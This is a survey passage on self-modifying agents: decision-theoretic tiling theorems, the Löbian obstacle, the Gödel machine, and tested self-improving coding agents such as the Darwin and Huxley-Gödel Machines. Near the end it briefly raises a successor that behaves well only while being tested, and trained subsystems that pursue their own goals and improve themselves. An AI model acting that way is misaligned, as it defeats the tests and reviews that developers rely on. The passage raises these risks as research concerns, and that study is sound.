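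| Assumption | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes exactly one other response, and can't force a further self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | Rewiring yourself to press green tomorrow is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire yourself and then pressing green anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Take the best possible pair of actions for today and tomorrow. The agent values "tomorrow I will do whatever that pair requires" at least as highly as it would if it knew the action. |
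| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the action that looks best for tomorrow on its own is also tomorrow's half of the best pair. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0 tomorrow, though it may not know what it will choose. |

Now let the agent consider rewiring itself today so that it presses green tomorrow.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, this is worth the same as pretending to rewire itself today and pressing green tomorrow.
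2. That is one pair of actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair that leaves out self-modification today.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action today together with "tomorrow I will do my half of the best pair, whatever it is".
4. By Action Coordination, "my half of the best pair" is the same as "the action that looks best for tomorrow on its own".
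5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is already certain that it will take that action, so mentioning it adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action today.

Rewiring is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. The argument doesn't require predicting what the agent will press tomorrow, so it satisfies the Vingean principle in form. The button example is still excluded because it violates Action Coordination. If the agent expects to press red, red is the best choice for each press considered separately, even though pressing green both times would be best overall.

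Demski and colleagues expect that the limit on self-modification can be relaxed a good deal, but not removed. An agent that learns from experience can't find out whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

### Valuing a choice before knowing it

Most of the difficulty is now in step 3. Suppose the agent will choose between options X and Y tomorrow. By its own probabilities, X is worth 60 and Y is worth 50, but it hasn't yet done the long calculation needed to compare them. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the calculation will favour X. If it values choosing X at 60 and choosing Y at 50, then "whatever I choose tomorrow" is worth 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57. Forcing itself to choose X is worth 60, so it prefers to rewire itself.

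Faith in Joint Argmax rules this case out by requiring the agent to value its unknown choice at 60 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. I think they are right. An agent that can do the whole calculation today knows it will choose X, so it meets the requirement automatically, but it doesn't need the abstract argument. An agent that does need the argument has no obvious reason to meet the requirement.

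Theorem 3's requirement also has no upper limit, so an overconfident agent can satisfy it. An agent that valued tomorrow's choice at 1,000 would not want to change itself, however badly it was going to choose.

The assumption is much like the missing step in A1's argument for building A0. A1 knew that A0's actions would pass A0's test, but couldn't conclude that they would be safe. Here the agent knows that tomorrow's action will come out best by its own test, and needs to conclude that it will be as good as the best action it could name today. No theorem rules out that conclusion, which is progress over the Löbian obstacle, but the agent doesn't derive it. The 2018 result needed nearly the same assumption about "whatever I do next".

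Logical induction offers some support for it. If a logical inductor kept pricing "whatever I choose" below the best specific option, and the agent kept choosing that option, a trader could profit from the difference. So the gap should close over time for decisions the agent makes regularly, but self-modification isn't one of them. Theorem 3 also assumes that the agent uses the same probabilities today and tomorrow, so it doesn't yet cover a successor with better judgement.

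### Agents that are still calculating

In steps 3 to 5, the agent must take expected values of its own expected values. Demski and colleagues suggest that Christiano's self-describing probabilities could make these steps rigorous, but no agent could calculate those probabilities. For a more realistic theorem they return to logical induction, which causes a new problem for UDT. An updateless agent acts on its earliest probabilities, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so commitments based on them would be arbitrary.

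Demski and colleagues want an agent that ignores its bad early probabilities unless it has a reason to stick to them. In a variant of Omega's game that illustrates this, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, a UDT 1.1 agent uses them to estimate the chance of heads, and pays if the estimate is below 10/11. If Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible series of practice tosses, the agent ignores the tosses it saw and always pays, because the coin is fair on average. A UDT agent therefore already learns from evidence when doing so is to its advantage, and Demski and colleagues hope to make it learn from its own calculations in the same way.

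To do that, the agent has to treat a new set of prices as something it observes. But a sentence that lists all of today's prices is far longer than any sentence that has a price today. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for the probabilities of these long sentences, so that each day's new prices amount to an ordinary update on an observation. The rules still permit some silly beliefs, such as an agent's certainty that its prices will never change. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would lead to a better tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

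Current self-improving systems differ greatly from all of these models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites the research on tiling but treats it as an open question whether safety requirements persist when systems based on language models repeatedly revise their own methods of improvement. According to the survey, if a new version will choose later successors, developers have to recheck whatever they had established about the old version.

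## Self-improving programs, from the Gödel machine to systems that test their changes

A decade before Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper on tiling, Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. The design has turned out to be impractical, and the self-improving programs that work today test their changes rather than prove them worthwhile.

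### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs that share a computer: a problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, and a proof searcher. The machine's utility is usually the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.

The proof searcher works from axioms about:

- the hardware, and how each instruction changes the computer's memory
- the initial contents of that memory, including the machine's own program
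- the environment, as far as anyone knows how it responds to the machine's outputs
- rewards, costs and the utility function
- arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings.

One axiom of a Gödel machine might be that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The machine can hold a full description of its own program for the same reason that a quine can print itself.

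The searcher runs short programs called proof techniques instead of going through all proofs in order of length. These programs build proofs with instructions such as "add axiom n" or "apply rule k to lines m and n", and no instruction can add an invalid line. One instruction reads part of the memory and adds the contents as a theorem, so the machine can establish what a calculation returns by running it.

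Each technique w has a probability P(w) and gets that share of the search time. If w needs f steps to produce its proof, the search finds the proof after roughly f/P(w) steps. For example, if there are 10 equally likely instructions, a technique with 30 of them has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, so the search takes about 10³⁰ times as long as running the technique alone. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its searcher too, but it has to use the original, slow searcher to find the proof that justifies the first such rewrite.

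A proof technique can also write a program, called `switchprog`, that would carry out a rewrite. The searcher is looking for a proof of this target theorem:

utility if `switchprog` starts at time t > utility if it does not.

When a proof ends in a sentence of this form, the machine checks that time t hasn't passed, waits until t, and hands control to `switchprog`. `switchprog` may then replace the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function. If the best plan is to repeat one action forever as fast as possible, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

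### What the optimality theorem covers

If the machine doesn't switch, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore includes the value of every rewrite the searcher would find. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem follows almost immediately: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for an alternative.

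Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", but he compares it only with what this machine would otherwise have done, given its searcher and remaining time. Some other program might do far better. Consistent axioms are also not enough, because a consistent theory such as PA + □⊥ proves false sentences. The target theorem has to be true, so the axioms must be sound for sentences of this kind.

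In a list of answers to common questions, Schmidhuber considers whether a good first rewrite could lead to a destructive later one. He answers that the machine makes the first rewrite only after proving it useful with all its later consequences included, so it doesn't need a separate proof for each level of self-improvement. This accurately describes what the proof has to establish, but leaves open whether the machine could ever find one.

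### Where the machine needs to trust itself

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show why it usually couldn't. Their agent has a default action, the fallback, and an untrusted component, the suggester. The suggester may propose another action if it supplies a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. A Gödel machine is essentially an agent of this kind whose fallback is to carry on as a Gödel machine.

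Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite into a new version with the same design and the same theory.

1. Assume the agent can prove that the new version's fallback is at least as good as its own.
2. From the new version's code, the agent can prove that the new version will either take its fallback action or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
3. To conclude that the new version will do at least as well as its fallback, the agent has to get from "T proves that this action is at least as good" to "this action is at least as good".

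Step 3 needs the soundness schema for T, so the agent faces the Löbian obstacle. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Gödel machine proves statements about expected utility, unlike the goal-directed agents for which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff stated the obstacle. This difference doesn't help here because, although probabilities describe the environment, the agent still uses ordinary proof to reason about its successor's code.

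One of Schmidhuber's examples runs into this problem. He suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time needed to make the change. The faster machine would find the same proofs sooner, which is an advantage if they lead to good rewrites. But if the axioms were inconsistent, it might reach a disastrous rewrite sooner. The machine can't rule this out without proving that its axioms are consistent.

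Fallenstein and Soares find a further difficulty in proving that switching is strictly better, because the machine needs an upper limit on what it would achieve without switching. An inconsistent machine could approve any policy its suggester happened to propose, including the best one. Since the machine can't prove its own consistency, it can't rule this out.

Some rewrites avoid both difficulties. Suppose the machine is in a long set-up phase that earns nothing, while pressing a lever would earn the highest possible reward at every step. A rewrite that starts pressing the lever immediately needs no further proofs, and the old program could never make up the reward lost by waiting. The optimality theorem also remains true, because it concerns only the rewrites that the machine carries out. However, the machine may carry out hardly any rewrites that leave a proof searcher in control.

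*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the theorem to programs built on language models. The axioms and the utility function are data that the program can read but not change. Every later version therefore uses the same theory, which is the case that the Löbian obstacle concerns.

Schmidhuber's answers predate the objection by several years. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* gives a more general reply. It argues that anyone who uses a logic must already believe, outside the logic, that its proofs are sound, and that this belief should extend to other agents' proofs. That is reasonable for finished proofs, but a Gödel machine can check those anyway. To approve a successor, it needs the belief as a premise about proofs that don't exist yet. Adding the belief as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent, so it has to change the rule for acting instead, as in Weaver's proposal.

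Fallenstein and Soares offer a partial repair for their own agent. Suppose the utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps have smaller and smaller weights that add up to a fixed total. The claim that a new policy is at least as good as the fallback is then equivalent to this:

For all N and M, the new policy's weighted utility over the first N steps, plus all the weight remaining after step N, is at least the fallback's weighted utility over the first M steps.

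If a program can calculate the utilities and weights, it can check each case, so the whole claim is Π₁. The agents can therefore use Fallenstein's infinite chain of sound theories, in which each theory proves that the next is consistent. This repair doesn't work for the Gödel machine because of the problem with its fallback.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber preferred proof to testing because a machine with only one life can't try out a lifelong policy and then choose another. But in the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues had used testing, with an algorithm that reviewed a program's changes to itself and undid those that had not led to faster reward.

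Computer code is much easier to test than a lifelong policy, since a program can attempt the same task as often as necessary. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses such testing to improve coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite the code but not the model.

The system keeps an archive that starts with a single agent. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its own attempts at a benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on coding tasks.

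The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent. Zhang and colleagues keep weaker agents because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a useful one later.

The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix problems in existing Python projects, and in Polyglot it has to complete programming tasks in several languages. The first agent solved 20.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best of its descendants solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Two control experiments did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in later agents didn't affect how further changes were made. In the other, the system kept no archive and always built on the latest version.

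The experiment measured improvement on these benchmarks, but its results do not guarantee that the next change will be an improvement. It also relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding is better at improving itself.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found it weak. They compared the score each system uses to choose parents with the best result that a parent's descendants later achieved. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for a similar system called SICA.

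Their system scores an agent by the share of tests passed across its whole family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. For example, suppose an agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two children pass 6 and 8 of 10. The family's score is 18/30, or 60%. If another agent passes 5 of 10 but its two children pass only 3 and 4 of 10, that family scores 40%. The system would be more likely to modify the first agent again, even though the second did better on its own tests. Family scores had a correlation of 0.78 with later success.

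The system also separates making new agents from testing old ones. It can abandon an agent after a few failures, and it adds a new one only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents. All three systems started from the same agent and had the same budget of 800 tests:

| | 60 SWE-bench tasks | Polyglot | Computing time on Polyglot (CPU-hours) |
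|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench before it used up its budget. The time saved is more convincing than the difference in scores, because 56.7% and 53.3% of 60 tasks differ by only two tasks.

In a longer run on all 500 tasks, with 8,000 tests, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang, Piękos and colleagues then tried the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used. It solved 40.1%, up from 34.8% for its original ancestor, so the gains carried over to new tasks. A leading human-designed agent using the same language model solved 39.6%, one task fewer.

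### The theorem that links it to the Gödel machine

The family score is an estimate of a quantity called clade-metaproductivity, or CMP. (A clade is an ancestor with all its descendants.) An agent's CMP is the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a program that could look up the true CMP of any agent could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

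- Only the performance of the final agent matters, with no rewards along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so the expected result doesn't depend on when they take place or what happened before.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every change uses exactly one unit of the budget.

A Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by comparing the future that starts from the new program with the future that starts from the old one. Under these assumptions, CMP measures the value of each future.

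The theorem assumes that tests can be repeated, which removes Schmidhuber's main reason for using proof. It also assumes that proofs use no resources, which removes the main drawback of proof. The true CMP already includes the value of all later rewrites, which a Gödel machine has difficulty proving. The theorem identifies a sensible quantity to estimate, but it guarantees nothing about the estimate and doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle for a machine that has to prove the value itself.

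### Formal limits on what an agent may output

Tests provide little evidence about untested inputs. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines learning with proofs that cover every input. A language model writes an agent program that calls other models. For each call, it also writes a contract in first-order logic that defines an acceptable output.

Suppose a customer-service agent may never refund more than the customer paid. The system samples an output from the model and checks it against the contract. If the model doesn't produce an acceptable output, the system uses a fallback that it has already verified, such as refunding nothing.

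SEVerA searches for a candidate program, proves that the program obeys the required constraints, and then trains the models inside it to do the task better. The proof covers every setting of the models' parameters, so training can't make the program violate the constraints. Banerjee and colleagues tried the system on program verification, symbolic mathematics and tool use under a company policy. It never violated a constraint, and it performed better than other methods, including some without constraints.

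The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the proof that the contract holds doesn't depend on how well the models reason. But the guarantee covers only what the constraints express, so an agent that refuses every refund still obeys the rule about refunds.

### Statistical certificates

Some guarantees are only probabilistic. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider a program that learns to make predictions and can also change the kind of model it uses. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, they show that requiring a proof before each change doesn't protect the program's ability to learn if the utility function is badly chosen. If the utility function rewards a close fit to the available data and gives even a slight bonus for more flexible models, the program may adopt more and more flexible models, each with a valid proof that it raises utility, until it can no longer learn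 reliably from a limited amount of data.

Their alternative accepts a change only if it passes two gates. One limits how flexible the new model may be, by requiring it to belong to a family of models chosen in advance. The other requires

new measured error ≤ old measured error − (2ε + τ),

where both measurements use data kept apart from training. With high probability, every model in the family has a measured error within ε of its true error, and τ is the improvement required. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, the measured error has to fall by at least 5 points. Even if the old model looked 2 points worse than it was and the new one 2 points better, the true improvement is still at least 1 point.

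The chance that the guarantee fails doesn't grow with the number of changes, because the bound on ε covers the whole family at once. This addresses Yudkowsky's concern that separate risks add up over many rewrites. But the guarantee requires new data to come from the same source as the old, and it covers only the error rate. It also allows only a finite number of changes. If the true error starts at 30% and each change removes at least 1 percentage point, there can be at most 30 changes.

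The five designs differ in what they leave outside the program's control:

| Design | What stays fixed | What may change | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | hardware, clock and inputs | all software, including the axioms and the proof searcher | if the axioms are sound, each rewrite beats waiting for another |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | language model, benchmark, archive and method of choosing parents | the agent's tools, instructions and other code | nothing beyond the measured scores |
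| Huxley-Gödel Machine | language model, benchmark and search method | the agent's tools, instructions and other code | nothing beyond the measured scores, since the theorem needs the true CMP |
| SEVerA | required constraints and the verifier | the agent program and its models' parameters | every output obeys the constraints |
| Two gates | family of models, thresholds and source of data | the model that makes predictions | with high probability, each change lowers the true error by at least τ |

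According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also let the agent edit the procedure that makes the changes.

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI practise a looser kind of self-improvement, in which current models help build their successors by writing code and carrying out research. The developers judge each successor by tests and human review, without a proof of how it will behave.

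### Does the Löbian obstacle matter in practice?

Critics have long argued that the obstacle comes from a needlessly naive strategy. In an early online exchange about stable self-modification, a researcher with experience in program verification pointed out that an agent can choose to consider only successors that are easy to analyse.

One standard method sorts the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups. It draws an arrow from one group to another if a state in the first could lead to a state in the second. If no path of arrows reaches a group that contains a bad state, the program is safe, and a computer can always check whether such a path exists. The method rejects some safe programs, but the agent can propose another.

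The main reply relied on the Vingean principle. Version 1 of an AI can't analyse version 1,000,000, which may use design principles that nobody knows yet, so it can only argue that each version approves only safe successors. The critic relied on the same kind of argument when trusting an AI that demands a safety proof for each change. The dispute was over whether the AI itself must be able to make the argument.

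Another participant described a robot arm that bakes cakes inside a box, which also contains a puppy and a button that kills the puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. If the robot may also rewrite its own code, the module has to approve each rewrite. It could easily approve a faster sorting routine, because the routine returns the same results as the old one. With a conservative test like Milawa's, it could also approve some changes to itself. A new module with a better way of predicting danger is harder to approve, because the old module can't check the new one's judgements case by case.

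Another objection is that people predict their own and each other's behaviour reasonably well without formal proof, so an AI might trust its successors in the same way. Defenders of the research answered with a thought experiment about a computer emulation of a human brain that tries to improve itself through billions of small changes. They expected the emulation either to end up with different values or to stop long before it had made all the changes, because ordinary reasoning couldn't make it confident enough in each one.

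If every change is a separate risk, keeping the total risk over a billion changes below 1% requires the risk of each to be about 1 in 100 billion. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 billion independent trials of each change with no failures. By comparison, the longest run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 8,000 tests in total.

But the risks may not be separate, as the two-gate method shows, and developers who notice that a new version is worse can return to the old one. The argument for proof is strongest for failures that can't be reversed or that tests wouldn't reveal, such as a successor that behaves well only while it is being tested.

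In a more recent exchange, a reader asked why tiling research doesn't simply assume that some outer part of the learning algorithm stays fixed, since the AI inside could still become very powerful. A tiling researcher replied that the Löbian approach no longer seemed the most promising. Probabilistic results might be strong enough, and proving that the whole system is safe seemed better than proving that every action is. The researcher still doubted that a fixed outer algorithm would be enough, because training can produce a system whose workings nobody understands, and part of that system might pursue its own goals and start improving itself.

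For the systems that exist now, the critics are largely right about the obstacle itself. None of the working systems in the table has to trust its successor's reasoning, because the same benchmark, verifier or statistical test checks every version. This becomes less true as AI models take over the checking. If a model writes the tests for its successor, and the successor writes the tests for the version after that, no fixed check remains, and developers need some other reason to trust the tests.
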